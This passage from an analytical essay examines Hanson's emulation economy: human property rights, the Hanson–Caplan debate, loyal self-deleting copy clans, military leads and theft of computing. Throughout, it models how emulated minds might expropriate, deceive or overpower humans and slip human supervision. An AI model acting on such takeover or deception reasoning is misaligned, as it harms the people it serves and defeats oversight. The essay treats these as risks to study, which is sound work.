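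|---|---|---|
| 15 years | $1.05 million | All of it |
| 18 months | about $1.6 million | about 70% |
| 1 year | $2 million | 55% |
| 1 month | $4.1 billion | 0.03% |

If the economy doubles every month, it doubles 12 times in a year, so a firm that is going to lose a lawsuit can keep nearly everything by delaying the outcome, without bribing the judge or hiding money. At the 18-month doubling time in Hanson's growth model, delay is costly but not disastrous.

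Legislators could fix this case by tying interest on court awards to a share price index, but they would have to do it beforehand, because passing a law can easily take a year too. A parliament elected for four years could serve through the entire emulation era without facing another election. According to the British Academy's *Navigating governance for transnational and planetary challenges*, governments often struggle to keep up with new technology already.

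Some of the questions would also be hard to settle quickly. Hanson told the Los Angeles Review of Books that firms would first scan the most productive professionals, but would soon want younger people who could adapt to the new economy. In his talk, he mentioned five-year-olds. The scan would probably destroy the child's brain, so firms would be asking parents for something close to permission to kill their children in return for a chance at founding a successful clan. A country might argue about that for decades, but Hanson thinks the whole transition could take five years.

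Emulated judges running at 1,000 times human speed could finish a case that takes a subjective year in less than nine hours, during which an economy that doubles every month would grow by under 1%. The summaries on Hanson's website describe other advantages, such as archived copies that could show what somebody knew or intended at a given time, and short-lived police copies that could search private files and report only violations of the law.

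Hanson expects competition to spread better institutions as well as better machines. Slate Star Codex calls this "a dangerous assumption for futurology". In Overcoming Bias, Hanson fairly complains that futurists usually imagine great improvements in physical technology but none in social technology. Competing cities might well settle on good courts after a few subjective centuries, but the first loans to copies would come under existing courts. Human legislators would have to decide, at human speed, whether to hand cases over to emulated judges.

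Human litigants would then have trouble keeping up. If a court gives a human investor 30 days to answer a claim, a judge running at 1,000 times human speed waits 82 subjective years while the economy nearly doubles. If the court doesn't wait, it decides her case before she has read the papers. She could hire an emulated lawyer, but she would have no time to check the lawyer's work.

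## Whether human owners would keep their wealth

Human investors would have a great deal at stake in those fast courts, because in Hanson's models most of them have no income except from their investments. They would own nearly everything at the start, since humans hold all the world's land, shares, patents and buildings today and would pay for the first scanners and computers. In 1994, Hanson imagined households that spread their wealth evenly over every kind of asset, including shares in firms that lend to emulations. Their wages collapse, but if emulations repay enough of those loans, the households gain more income from capital than they lose in wages, so they could stop working and still get richer.

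Caplan accepts this part of the argument in *What the Future Holds*, an earlier post on his blog, Bet On It. He even thinks Hanson's book is too gloomy in calling humans "marginalized". *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* argues that nobody would use that word for foragers and subsistence farmers if they owned 90% of the industrial world's financial assets and housing. Hanson replies in *Caplan on Age of Em* that he was acknowledging a common complaint from his audiences. People disliked humans no longer being at the centre of the action, even when they understood that humans could own most of the emulation economy for a while. Hanson and Caplan disagree about how long that ownership would last.

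### How far the human share could shrink

In Hanson's growth model, output grows by 45% a year once machines do most work, and the human population grows by 1.5%. If humans receive a fraction s of total income Y, and there are H of them, income per head is

s × Y / H.

Human income per head grows at the growth rate of s, the human share of total income, plus 45% for growth in total income, minus 1.5% for human population growth. It stays constant if s shrinks at 43.5% a year, compounded continuously, which is a fall of about 35% each year (e^(−0.435) ≈ 0.65). Humans who began with all the world's income would then have 11% of it after five years and 1.3% after ten, with the same income per head as when they started. If their share fell by only 10% a year, their income per head would rise by 39% a year.

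If the economy doubled every month, as in Hanson's book, humans' share of world income could halve every month. By the end of a two-year emulation era, humans could receive about one 17-millionth of world income, even if their income per person had not fallen.

The share could shrink like this without any theft. An investor with $1 million would earn $470,000 a year at the 47% interest rate that accompanies 45% growth. To keep a constant fraction of the world's capital, she would have to reinvest $450,000 and live on $20,000. If she spent $455,000 instead, her wealth would grow by 1.5% a year, just enough to keep up with the population, and her family's share of the economy would fall by 35% a year. Hanson's prediction that humans get rapidly richer therefore depends on their saving most of what they earn, as well as keeping their property.

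Humans lose their wages, which make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, before any of this growth helps them. A household that lost two-thirds of its income overnight, and whose remaining income grew by 43.5% a year, would need two and a half years to recover. If that income doubled every month, it would need less than two months.

A constant income might also buy less of anything that emulations want. In Overcoming Bias' *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson suggests that richer neighbours could outbid your descendants for homes with a sea view. Suppose a tenant spends 10% of a constant income on rent, and rents rise as fast as the economy. At 45% a year, rent would take all of her income after about five years. The landlord, who may also be human, would get richer. Hanson told MIT that emulations would crowd into a few dense cities and leave the rest of the Earth to humans, "at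 least for a while", so tenants elsewhere might escape the worst rent increases.

### People who own nothing

These figures are all averages. Someone with no savings, pension or house starts with no share, and growth doesn't give them one. Baum quotes Hanson's book as saying that people without a stake in the emulation economy are "likely to starve". According to *Superintelligence 17*, another set of notes from the online reading group, the philosopher Nick Bostrom expects a similar division, in which owners of capital become very wealthy and everyone else may depend on charity or redistribution. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, adds dividends as another source of income in a world where AI has pushed wages below subsistence.

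Fast growth would eventually make such support cheap. If a fund held 1% of all capital and reinvested enough to keep that share, then after ten years of 45% growth it would be worth 90% as much as all the world's capital at the start. But the fund couldn't pay out the returns it reinvested, and the people it was meant for would need money in the first year. Somebody would have to set up a larger fund, or one of the taxes or insurance schemes that Hanson proposes, before wages collapsed.

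In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson argues that modest savings today and secure property rights later could keep many of our descendants alive among much richer neighbours. A family can save on its own, but its property rights would depend on the emulations, who would soon outnumber humans and could outthink them.

### Short people and tall people

In a 1994 article, Hanson considers a scenario in which emulations refuse to repay their loans and seize property by force. He compares this to our children refusing to repay their student loans or to pay for Social Security, the American public pension, and to short people rising up tonight and killing all the tall people.

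Most societies contain many groups that could take over if their members coordinated, but such revolts are rare. Hanson argues that short people don't kill the tall because they would have to worry about which group came next, perhaps the blond, and because they have tall friends. In his IEEE Spectrum essay, he adds that short and tall people trade with and marry one another, which makes a war between them almost unthinkable. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations, or between slaves and masters.

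He concludes that people should let emulations live and work among them, and that both should borrow and lend through the same institutions. He considers it risky to banish emulations to space or the oceans, or to treat them as property. In a footnote, he extends the argument to any AI capable of wanting to revolt. In a related law review article, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that giving AIs the right to own property and make contracts would reduce the risk of violent conflict with humans.

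Hanson's comparison assumes that the rebels would fear becoming the next victims. Short people have that fear partly because height varies continuously, so nobody can say where the killing would stop. The line between biological humans and emulations is much clearer, so a fast emulation could support expropriating everybody with a biological brain without fearing that it might be next.

The comparison also assumes friendship between humans and emulations, which the difference in speed makes difficult. For an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed, an hour's conversation with a human lasts about six subjective weeks. It could slow down to human speed for the conversation, but its colleagues would do six weeks of work in that hour. Early emulations that run at human speed and have living parents and spouses would have much closer ties to humans than emulations that had spent subjective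 centuries among their own kind.

If short people killed or robbed tall people, they would also lose the work that tall people do. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, a ten-point summary of his view published on Bet On It, Caplan points out that humans in Hanson's scenario no longer contribute anything to the economy and live purely as rentiers. The emulations would lose very little output by killing or robbing them. Hanson's argument from integration is thus strongest early in the transition, when humans still do useful work and many emulations still have human relatives.

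### Why workers don't rob the retired

Hanson's other argument relies less on friendship. In an early version on Overcoming Bias, he compares living among vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to sell and mainly needs the locals to respect her property. She needn't share their values if the law that protects her property is the same one they use to keep the peace among themselves.

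In the passage of *The Age of Em* that Caplan quotes, Hanson calls it "a reasonable hope" that humans will become the retirees of the emulation world. Workers today don't kill retired people and take their property, partly because they have retired friends and relatives, and partly because this would endanger the legal and financial system they use too. Hanson admits the comparison is imperfect, since workers expect to retire one day and emulations don't expect to become human. But emulations also retire, usually to a much slower speed, and a slow emulation is about as easy to rob as a human. A working emulation that wants a safe retirement therefore has a reason to protect the property of slow minds in general.

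The argument holds only if humans and emulations rely on the same legal, financial and political systems, or closely connected ones, and if emulations believe that taking human property would make their own less secure. Any social ties between humans and emulations would strengthen the argument.

The contract lawyer example shows when that belief would be correct. Each copy pays 10% interest, or $5,000 a year, on the $50,000 it borrowed for its computer. Suppose a city of these copies cancels its debts to human lenders. Each existing copy saves $5,000 a year. But if lenders no longer trust the city and demand 20%, every new copy there costs $5,000 a year more than a copy elsewhere, and competing cities can undercut it. In a fast-growing economy, new copies would soon outnumber the old ones, and the city would lose more than it had gained.

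This punishment depends on who the new lenders are. Emulated lenders may notice that the city cancelled only debts to biological humans and continue lending at 10%, in which case the city keeps its $5,000 per copy and loses nothing. Such a selective default would be much harder if humans, working emulations and retired emulations all held their savings in the same funds, because a legislature could not cancel debts to a fund without also taking savings from emulations. This is a practical reason to follow Hanson's advice to mix human and emulation institutions, and people could begin doing so before the first emulation retires.

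### A small risk, repeated a hundred times

Caplan's objection is that many emulated generations would pass within one human year. He writes that even if each generation has only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, the chance per human year is "around 40%". If p is the risk in each generation and n the number of generations, humans keep their property through all of them with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that they lose it is

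1 − (1 − p)^n.

If the risk is 0.5% per generation, the cumulative risk over 100 generations is 1 − 0.995^100, or 39%, which matches Caplan's figure. A typical emulation experiences 1,000 subjective years in an objective year, so fitting 100 generations into that year makes each only ten subjective years long. With a more familiar generation length of 25 years, there are 40 generations and the risk is 18%.

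| Length of a generation | Generations per objective year | Risk in one year | Risk in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 subjective years | 100 | 39% | 63% |
| 25 subjective years | 40 | 18% | 33% |
| 100 subjective years | 10 | 5% | 10% |

The formula assumes that each generation faces the same risk, independently of the others. That would be wrong if the danger depended mostly on some lasting feature of emulations or their laws. Suppose there is a 5% chance that emulations turn out hostile, with a 10% risk of expropriation in every generation, and a 95% chance that they turn out harmless. The risk in the first generation is again 0.5%, but the total over 100 generations is only 5%, because extra generations add no danger if emulations are harmless.

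The risk could also rise over time. In his ten-point summary, Caplan expects emulations to develop a separate identity and separate social networks within a few of their generations, which would make them more willing to attack humans. If the risk were 0.5% per generation for the first 50 generations and 1% for the next 50, the cumulative risk over all 100 generations would be 53%.

Generations may also matter less for emulations than for people, because copies inherit their original's preferences exactly. A clan could keep copying an archived member who remembers her human mother. But emulations would conduct politics in subjective time, so their legislators could hold a four-hour debate on abolishing human shareholdings in about 14 objective seconds. Seizing farms or power stations would take much longer, but most human wealth in Hanson's scenario consists of shares and loans, which can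 be taken by altering records.

Caplan invented the 0.5% figure, but it is generous to Hanson. At that rate, an owning class would keep its property for 200 generations on average, or 5,000 years if each generation lasts 25 years. No legal system has lasted that long. If 100 generations pass in a year, keeping the yearly risk to 1% would require a risk of only about 1 in 10,000 per generation. It is hard to see what evidence could show that the risk is that low, even if the true yearly risk is less than the formula gives because generations resemble one another.

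Caplan's risk of 39% a year corresponds to a λ of 50% in the earlier wage formula, so growth could stay at 45% even if the people who financed it had a good chance of losing everything.

### Hanson's reply and the Soho Forum debate

Hanson didn't dispute the arithmetic. He replied that Caplan had taken him to be offering more reassurance than he could. He wrote that he would have been remiss not to mention a reasonable hope, but that this was quite different from telling people not to worry. Caplan answered that he wasn't asking for guarantees. His own argument implied that humans would probably be wiped out a year into the emulation era, and he wanted to know whether it was wrong and, if so, why.

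Hanson and Caplan debated in New York on 17 October 2016. Hanson argued for the resolution that robots would eventually dominate the world and eliminate humans' ability to earn wages, and Caplan argued against it (Soho Forum, 2016). The comparison with retired people came up again that evening, according to *What Will Happen When the Robots Take Over?* (Skenazy, 2016).

In his Econlib account of the debate (2016), Caplan complains that Hanson used "dominate" in a very weak sense, roughly to be the most important part of something. Hanson said that tractors already dominate agriculture, and denied that Mark Zuckerberg dominates Facebook. By that definition, emulations could dominate an economy that humans own and control. But Caplan also reports that Hanson eventually admitted to a 30% chance that emulations would exterminate mankind within a year of their creation. Hanson commented below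 the post that he had meant to say "at most, not at least", and wasn't sure what he had actually said.

The 30% figure is an upper limit, so the best guess could be much lower. It is still very high for somebody describing a comfortable retirement, and it covers only extermination. Emulations could also take humans' property and let them live, so the risk to property must be at least as high as the risk to life. With 100 generations in the year, a 30% risk corresponds to about 0.36% per generation, not far below Caplan's figure.

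A human investor might accept the risk to her wealth. On Caplan's numbers, a year of monthly doubling gives her a 61% chance of multiplying her money by 4,096 and a 39% chance of losing it. She would feel differently if she might also lose her life, a danger she couldn't avoid by selling her shares.

### Whether emulations could take wealth without force

Baum doubts that emulations would need to revolt to take humans' wealth. If they are so much smarter than humans and so keen on profit, he argues, they could surely "trick, threaten, or otherwise entice" humans into handing it over. He expects humans to die out or, at best, to survive on whatever the emulations leave them.

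Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that some people have always been much smarter than others, and that the less smart have usually kept their often considerable wealth. Wealth and intelligence are only weakly correlated among individuals, and he thinks tricks and threats explain little of that correlation. Retired people also control great wealth today, although they tend to be physically, mentally and socially weaker than workers. He thought humans should worry more about what comes after the emulation era.

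This history is good evidence against a general rule that the smartest end up with everything, but it covers a limited range of differences. A clever salesman today thinks at about the same speed as his customers. An emulated salesman running a thousand times faster would have nearly 17 subjective hours to prepare his next sentence while a human took a minute to consider an offer. He could also test his pitch on thousands of copies of himself beforehand.

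Humans could protect themselves by making fewer decisions. An investor who puts all her money into a broad fund, under rules that let her withdraw only a small part each year, would give a trickster few chances to cheat her. Emulations would run the fund, so she would also need competing emulated auditors who earn more by exposing fraud than by joining it. Baum doesn't explain why such competition would fail for nearly all humans at once, and Hanson's examples don't show that it would work at the speeds at which emulations run.

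Neither of Hanson's arguments for safety refutes Baum's objection. Swindlers want property law to continue because it protects what they have taken. If emulations acquired most human wealth through contracts that were bad for the humans, the courts might enforce every contract.

### Would emulations be docile slaves?

Caplan believes that none of this would happen, because he expects most emulations to be slaves. In a July 2016 post, he argues that neither most people nor the law would see emulations as human. Humans would decide whose brains to copy and where the copies woke up, and with no moral or legal obstacle they would do whatever paid best. In his view, the only selfish reason not to enslave a worker is uncertainty about how much that worker can do. An employer could remove this uncertainty by making a few dozen copies, giving them life-or-death incentives, and then demanding the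 same output from all the others under threat of horrible pain. The owners would have little reason to fear a rebellion, since they would have chosen docile people to copy.

Caplan doesn't think emulations would be conscious, so he considers this a great outcome, with humans both rich and safe.

Hanson argued that there was no good reason to expect most emulations to be slaves, though he never claimed that none would be. He points out that most people in history were free even when competition was strong. He takes research on motivation to suggest that threats of pain work only for routine physical labour. He says the best comparison for emulations would be the few hundred most productive people alive, and that nobody gets good work from such people by torturing them.

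Caplan answers that this research covers workers who are free to quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists, who couldn't quit and worked under threat of death, produced a bomb quickly. He attributes the low output of Soviet and Nazi labour camps to their purpose, which was to crush enemies. He adds that ordinary slave owners had to be careful with punishment because they didn't know what each slave could do. An owner who executed everybody below the 90th percentile of output would kill 90% of his workforce. Owners of nearly identical copies would know much better what to demand.

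In *Caplan Debate Status*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson complains that Caplan rests his claim on one example, the Soviet bomb, and sets aside a large body of research because little of it explicitly covers slaves. The research Hanson cites comes from free workers, and the Soviet bomb is a single project, so neither has evidence about skilled workers who can't quit and whose owners know exactly what they can do.

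In a comment on Caplan's post, Peter McCluskey identifies a more specific weakness. A human owner who checked on the workers once a day would see a typical emulation only once every three or four of its subjective years. McCluskey compares this to supervising sailors on the longest voyages of past centuries, and doubts that slavery ever worked well under such conditions. Top managers would run even faster and might do millennia of work between inspections. Other emulations would therefore have to handle routine supervision, and a firm that waited for human decisions would lose to one that let its emulated managers decide.

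Hanson and Caplan also tried to measure how much of the book depended on docility. Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages, and Caplan judged them 80% wrong. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson drops four quotations that he thinks Caplan misread or didn't really judge, which leaves 12 disagreements among 19 claims, or 63%. Half of those disagreements arise because Caplan takes emulations to be literally robot-like, with no personality in the human sense. Without them, Hanson says, Caplan would find him only 31% wrong. Hanson adds that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots, and asks Caplan to name any who are.

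Hanson expects the human share of income to fall slowly as free emulations earn and save, but Caplan says it would stay at 100% because emulations would be slaves and own nothing. If Caplan is right, humans wouldn't need the 35% margin.

### Caplan's dilemma

Caplan's two criticisms, one predicting that humans would be safe and the other that they would be exterminated, apply to different kinds of artificial mind. His ten-point summary says that if the minds are psychologically like robots, humans will stay in charge of politics and business, and nobody will expropriate them. If the minds are psychologically like humans, they will probably do terrible things to the first generation of humans to meet them. Hanson predicts emulations' friendships, cities and firms from human behaviour, so his argument requires human-like emulations. By Caplan's reasoning, the more accurate those predictions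 are, the less safe human property becomes.

Hanson takes a middle position, replying that emulations might be somewhat more submissive and hard-working than people today but still similar enough for comparisons to be useful. He notes that American, French and German men worked 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, and that workers in rich countries now accept more ranking and open dominance than most foragers would have. His own selection argument also partly supports Caplan. In 1994 he expected investors to look for people with pliable values, and in 2008 he wrote that if docile minds proved the most productive, the robot world might consist mainly of trillions of copies of a few of them.

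This middle position makes the prediction about emulated behaviour more plausible than Caplan allows, but it doesn't obviously make human owners safe. If McCluskey is right about supervision, docile workers would usually obey a fast emulated manager, not a distant human shareholder. McCluskey expects such managers to feel empathy for their emulated staff but is less sure they would feel any for humans. A few ambitious managers with an obedient workforce could be more dangerous to shareholders than independent-minded workers who might refuse to help seize the shareholders' wealth.

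Hanson and Caplan also disagree about whether enslaving emulations would risk a revolt. Caplan thinks it would be safe because owners would copy only docile people. Hanson warned in 1994 that treating emulations as property might be "especially unwise" for anyone who wanted to keep the peace with them. Owners would have to decide between these views while the first emulations were new. If they chose badly, they might find out from workers who had already spent several subjective centuries thinking about their enslavement.

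## War, monopoly and loyal groups of copies

Emulations might turn on their owners, or they might fight for one government or one copy clan against everyone else. Hanson's models assume that many firms, clans and cities keep competing and that none can dictate to the rest. If one group took control during the transition, it could set wages, decide who owned the hardware and forbid its rivals to make copies. Whether Hanson's predictions came true would then depend on what that group wanted.

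In his 1994 article, Hanson saw "no clear military implications" in emulation beyond the speed of the transition and the general risks of change. A soldier with a recent backup needn't fear death, and if she is killed, her commander loses a body and a computer but keeps her training. Hanson regards this as cheap labour applied to fighting. Cheap labour doesn't determine whether attack costs more than defence, or how fast a country can arm relative to its economic growth.

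Attackers and defenders would both get cheap soldiers, but rulers have also had to worry about whether soldiers will obey. A general planning a coup today has to trust thousands of people, any of whom may refuse, desert or warn the other side. Hanson's article briefly discusses trust but doesn't connect it to war. He thought emulations might control their faces too well for anyone to detect deception, and so would need new ways to trust one another. He also guessed that some families of copies would be very loyal while others fought constantly, but he didn't ask what a government could do with an army recruited from a loyal family.

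### Copies that accept deletion

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) borrows the word "superorganism" from biologists, who use it for colonies of social insects. He applies it to a group of related emulations whose members will each sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

To produce trustworthy members, such a group could save the state of one emulation and run copies of it through psychological tests and staged situations, such as a fake bribe, while watching the software directly. If the copies stayed loyal, the group would start as many more as it needed from the same saved state, all with the same motives. It would delete each one after a short time, before experience could change its loyalties, and replace it with a fresh copy. The members would agree to this beforehand.

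As an invented example, suppose a secret plan needs 10,000 people, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of betraying it. The chance that nobody does is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. If the 10,000 are instead fresh copies of one emulation, all facing the same situation, nearly all of them will decide alike. The one-in-a-thousand risk then applies roughly once, and the plan has about a 99.9% chance of staying secret. In practice the copies' situations would differ, which would bring back some of the independent risk.

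The same uniformity is a weakness if an enemy steals a copy. The enemy could test millions of bribes, threats and lies on it, and whatever worked would probably work on the whole army.

Shulman gives several reasons why people might accept deletion. A survey asked philosophers about a machine that destroys someone's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. Shulman notes that this question concerns a successor, not a copy living alongside the original. Someone who regards deletion as death might still accept it for a cause, as soldiers do, especially if other copies will carry on her projects. Even an emulation that cares only about her own future has a reason to build loyalty, because if she is about to split in two and cares equally about both successors, she will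 want them to care about each other.

Competition could then spread these groups. A clan that runs each worker only in its best hour, like the emulated surgeon described earlier, might multiply its output on short tasks severalfold. Shulman expects even larger gains from experiments in which a clan teaches thousands of copies in different ways, keeps the best and deletes the rest. If ordinary emulated lawyers earn just the $15,000 a year they need, a clan whose members produce 20% more can pay up to $3,000 a year more for each computer. The ordinary lawyers can't match that, so they lose their hardware. Shulman thinks superorganisms could easily make up most of the emulation population in an unregulated market.

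Some laws might help superorganisms, the loyal groups of copies. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom points out that a ban on deleting emulations against their will would leave employers of ordinary emulations paying for the upkeep of workers they no longer need. Superorganisms wouldn't have that cost because their members volunteer to be deleted. Hanson suggested in 1994 that courts could hold every copy responsible for the crimes of any one of them, with clans insuring themselves against the fines. A clan would then have good reason to test its members' loyalty and watch them closely.

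### Deterrence without fear of death

Shulman describes two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Whichever strikes first destroys the other, but retaliation kills 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. If those inhabitants care mostly about themselves, a 90% chance of death will stop them from attacking. Members of a superorganism would treat the loss as ordinary deletion, and the survivors would make new copies as they built new hardware from the spoils. In an economy that doubles every month, tenfold growth takes about 3.3 months.

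Hanson's argument for peace assumes that every potential attacker has something of her own to lose. Short people who might attack tall people fear being attacked next, and working emulations hope to retire safely. Members of a superorganism have no separate lives or savings to protect, so this premise does not hold for them. Other powers can still deter the group, but only by threatening what the group as a whole wants.

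Deterrence could weaken even without superorganisms. Hanson expects ordinary emulations to keep archive copies, and those with an archive in a safe place face much less than a 90% chance of death. They still need somebody to pay for new hardware afterwards, so they have some reason to fear war, but less than a human in the same city. Backups therefore seem to affect deterrence as well as the supply of cheap labour.

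Shulman's example, however, has only two powers. If there are three of equal strength, and one loses 90% of its strength destroying another, it ends up a tenth as strong as the third, and stays that way if both survivors grow at the same rate. A superorganism could foresee this and would have a good reason not to attack, even if its members had little fear of deletion. Peace among loyal groups may therefore depend on having several of them.

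### How large a loyal group can get

Hanson replied to Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on Overcoming Bias. He accepts that coordination can bring huge gains, particularly in war, but doubts that shared values are the most efficient way to achieve it. He argues that even agents who agree perfectly on values can coordinate poorly, and that successful species and organisations enforce much more loyalty on small scales than on large ones. The parts of one brain share more values than the members of a family do, and a team shares more than a nation.

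Hanson also thinks that keeping copies loyal by deleting them would slow innovation. An emulation that returns to its saved state every evening forgets what it learned that day. If the clan instead lets its copies learn different jobs, it may have no easy way to merge them back into one mind. If it keeps only one version, it has to pick the one with the best average performance, which may be much worse at each job than a specialist. Evolution has long adapted human minds to loyal teams, and Hanson suspects that selecting for even more loyalty would make them less mentally agile.

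He argues that ordinary contracts could secure most of the gains Shulman describes. An emulation can agree before its creation that its life will end when it can no longer pay for its computer. Farmers long faced a similar threat, since they starved if their land produced too little. Emulations would need property rights anyway to protect themselves from other clans, and enforcing the same rights within a clan would add little to the cost.

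A commenter on the post argues that it matters which values a group shares. A million copies who each put their own survival first have identical values, but they will still fight over the last computer.

Hanson's argument is convincing for law firms and laboratories, where workers must learn from each job. It is weaker for guards, police and soldiers, who can often do tomorrow's work without remembering today's. Contracts are also a poor substitute for loyalty in those jobs, because a government relies on its soldiers most when courts can't enforce anything. The historical pattern Hanson cites also comes from organisms and armies that couldn't copy a tested officer.

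He also objects that a large mind's values may not separate easily from the rest of it. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Robin Hanson on Carl Shulman's recent paper* says this objection seems correct and, if true, would be enough to undermine Shulman's argument. But a saved state preserves an emulation's values together with everything else, so Shulman's method doesn't require anyone to separate them, only that the clan accept the forgetting. A reply in the same discussion argues that a large group can tolerate some drift in values if the rebels remain few and weak.

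Shulman thinks a state could staff its army, bureaucracy and police with billions of copies of one saved emulation, perhaps with a police copy for every other resident. These copies could enforce a democratic constitution or a permanent dictatorship. Assigning one officer to each of 20 million emulated lawyers, at $15,000 per officer, would cost $300 billion a year, as much as the lawyers earn. Workers near subsistence couldn't pay enough tax to fund this. Checking a random 1% of each lawyer's time would instead cost $3 billion a year, which a government could afford, and might deter most crimes and plots.

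Rulers with such a police force would depend much less on their subjects' cooperation. A participant in the forum discussion *A world of competing human emulations is a world I would actually want to live in* argues that modern democracies are stable partly because people could rise up and overthrow their governments. Emulations on private servers would lack that power, so the participant doesn't expect governments to keep defending their rights.

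### A three-month lead

A loyal group may also become too strong to resist just by starting first. Take two rival countries that each produce 100 units a month. One adopts emulations and begins to double its output every month, and the other does the same three months later. By then the first country produces 800 units and the second still produces 100. Both now double every month, so the first stays eight times larger. In general, the ratio between them is

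2^(lead / doubling time).

| Head start | Economy doubles monthly | Economy doubles yearly | Economy doubles every 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 times larger | 6% larger | 0.4% larger |
| 3 months | 8 times | 19% | 1.2% |
| 1 year | 4,096 times | 2 times | 5% |
| 49 months | 560 trillion times | 17 times | 21% |

The Soviet Union tested a fission bomb about 49 months after the United States did. Bostrom compares this with other technology races between the two countries, where the gap ranged from one month for launching a person into space to about 60 months for missiles with several independently aimed warheads. He concludes that leads of a few months to a few years are typical of strategically important technologies. When the economy doubles every 15 years, such leads have little effect on relative output. If it doubled every month, a country with a four-year lead would run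 into physical limits long before its rival had started.

A leader with eight times its rival's output may still produce fewer weapons. If the leader spends 2% of its 800 units of output on arms, it produces 16 units, while a frightened rival that spends half of its 100 units produces 50. The leader can respond by spending half of its output, or 400 units, but only if it notices in time and can convert its factories quickly. The outcome therefore depends on the speed of military build-up, which Hanson mentioned in 1994 but left open.

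The leader might also choose not to use its advantage. Between 1945 and 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and prominent people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, advocated threatening the Soviet Union with a first strike. Others wanted to trade the monopoly for a strong world government. The United States never launched a first strike. In 1946 it proposed giving up its monopoly to an international authority under the Baruch Plan, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan. American restraint is only one case, and the soldiers, voters and officials involved all had their own lives to lose.

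Trade would erode a country's lead in emulation, because machines earn more where they are scarce, so investors in the leading country would want to finance factories in the lagging one. Output would become more equal, although the leader's investors would own part of what the follower built. Spying would probably erode the lead more. A spy who stole an emulated engineer could make a million copies of her, whereas a spy who steals a design today still needs engineers who understand it. Even without theft, a follower would learn from the leader's success that emulation is possible.

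A follower that copies the leader's methods may also grow faster for a while, since it avoids the leader's mistakes. If it doubles every three weeks while the leader doubles every month, it closes an eightfold gap in about 29 weeks. That would be too late if the leader had already decided to attack.

The leading group would have to stay united too. For emulations running at 1,000 times human speed, a three-month lead lasts 250 subjective years. Copies that spend those years in different cities and jobs may end up as rivals. The group could prevent this by resetting copies to saved states, but they would forget most of what they had learned, and the group's lead depends on learning. It could reset only its soldiers and let its engineers learn, but the engineers might change their minds about what the soldiers should do.

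Fear of such leads could drive an arms race over emulation. Shulman argues that if one country permits self-sacrificing emulations and others restrict them, its faster growth could soon give it most of the world's economic and military power. Other countries might drop their restrictions to prevent this. Competition could also force clans to adopt changes that raise emulations' output but might drive them insane or alter their values. A clan that refused would earn too little to subsist.

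In his reply to Caplan about regulation, Hanson says that one city could dominate the world by deregulating first. If so, that is another reason to doubt that many powers will still be competing at the end of the transition.

### Stolen computers and a sudden arrival

A country could also gain a lead by stealing computers, without growing faster than its rivals. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that emulation would be comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights to computing time, but more likely to destabilise relations between states if that time is easy to steal.

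Stolen computing time is dangerous because the thief can immediately use it to run more copies that steal. Suppose two countries each have a million computers, and every day one seizes a fifth of the other's remaining computers. After ten days the victim has about 107,000 and the thief has nearly 1.9 million, almost 18 times as many. An economy that doubles every month grows by only 26% in that time. A serious security flaw could therefore give an attacker a larger advantage than a three-month head start, unless the victim disconnected its machines in time, which would also cut emulated workers off from their customers.

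Eckersley and Sandberg apply the same reasoning to secrecy. Publishing emulation technology openly appears to make it safer if people can keep their computers secure, but may be more dangerous if computers are deeply and unavoidably insecure. They point to some arguments that security is achievable, and so tentatively recommend open research and free software. Openness would also shorten leads, since rivals could start at about the same time, but it couldn't equalise their stocks of hardware.

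Their main conclusion about timing is that emulation is safer if it comes sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. Hanson made a similar argument against delay in 1994. A recent cost estimate shows how much timing could matter. The forum essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that running one emulation would take the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, which are powerful AI chips, at $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. The emulation would run at up to about five times human speed, so the equivalent of an hour of human thought would cost at least $4,000 to $16,000.

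Suppose these are today's prices and they halve every two years. If emulation worked now, it would take another 13 to 17 years for copies to undercut a lawyer who earns $50 an hour, and no government could afford an emulated army before then. If emulation first worked 20 years from now, an hour of thought would cost about $4 to $16. Copies could undercut the same lawyer immediately, and whoever had the technology first could start adding emulated soldiers by the million, as fast as they could get computers.

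A slow arrival also has dangers, because governments would have years to see what they stood to lose, and a country that expected to come second might attack while it still could. Bostrom expects emulation projects to be fairly easy to monitor, since they need a lot of equipment and would make steady, visible progress. This would reduce the risk of surprise but also help rivals find targets to sabotage. On balance, a gradual arrival still looks safer, because followers would have years to obtain the technology before a lead was worth much. But if the economy eventually doubled every month, any remaining lead would then become decisive.

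Eckersley and Sandberg also suggest, with less confidence, that scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them may be safer, because there would be more emulations at the start. This would presumably make it harder for a few people's copies to fill every important post. For the same reason, it would be worrying if cell models were the last technology ready, since computers would be cheap by then and the first successful team might have only a few scans.

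### One power or many

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent threats to its supremacy and control the most important matters in its domain, such as taxes and territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, as would a democratic world republic or even a moral code that everybody followed and enforced.

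A singleton could stop arms races and other destructive competition that separate states can't end by themselves, but its failures could harm everyone at once. When a state stagnates today, its people can emigrate, and its neighbours can overtake it or serve as an example. Under a bad singleton, there would be nowhere to emigrate to and no neighbouring states, and good surveillance might make it permanent. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form.

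In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom considers how the world could come under a single authority even if many powers survive the first transition to machine intelligence. A second transition, perhaps from emulations to designed AI, could give one power a decisive advantage, so an initial peace might not last. The powers might also unite by treaty to avoid wars and arms races.

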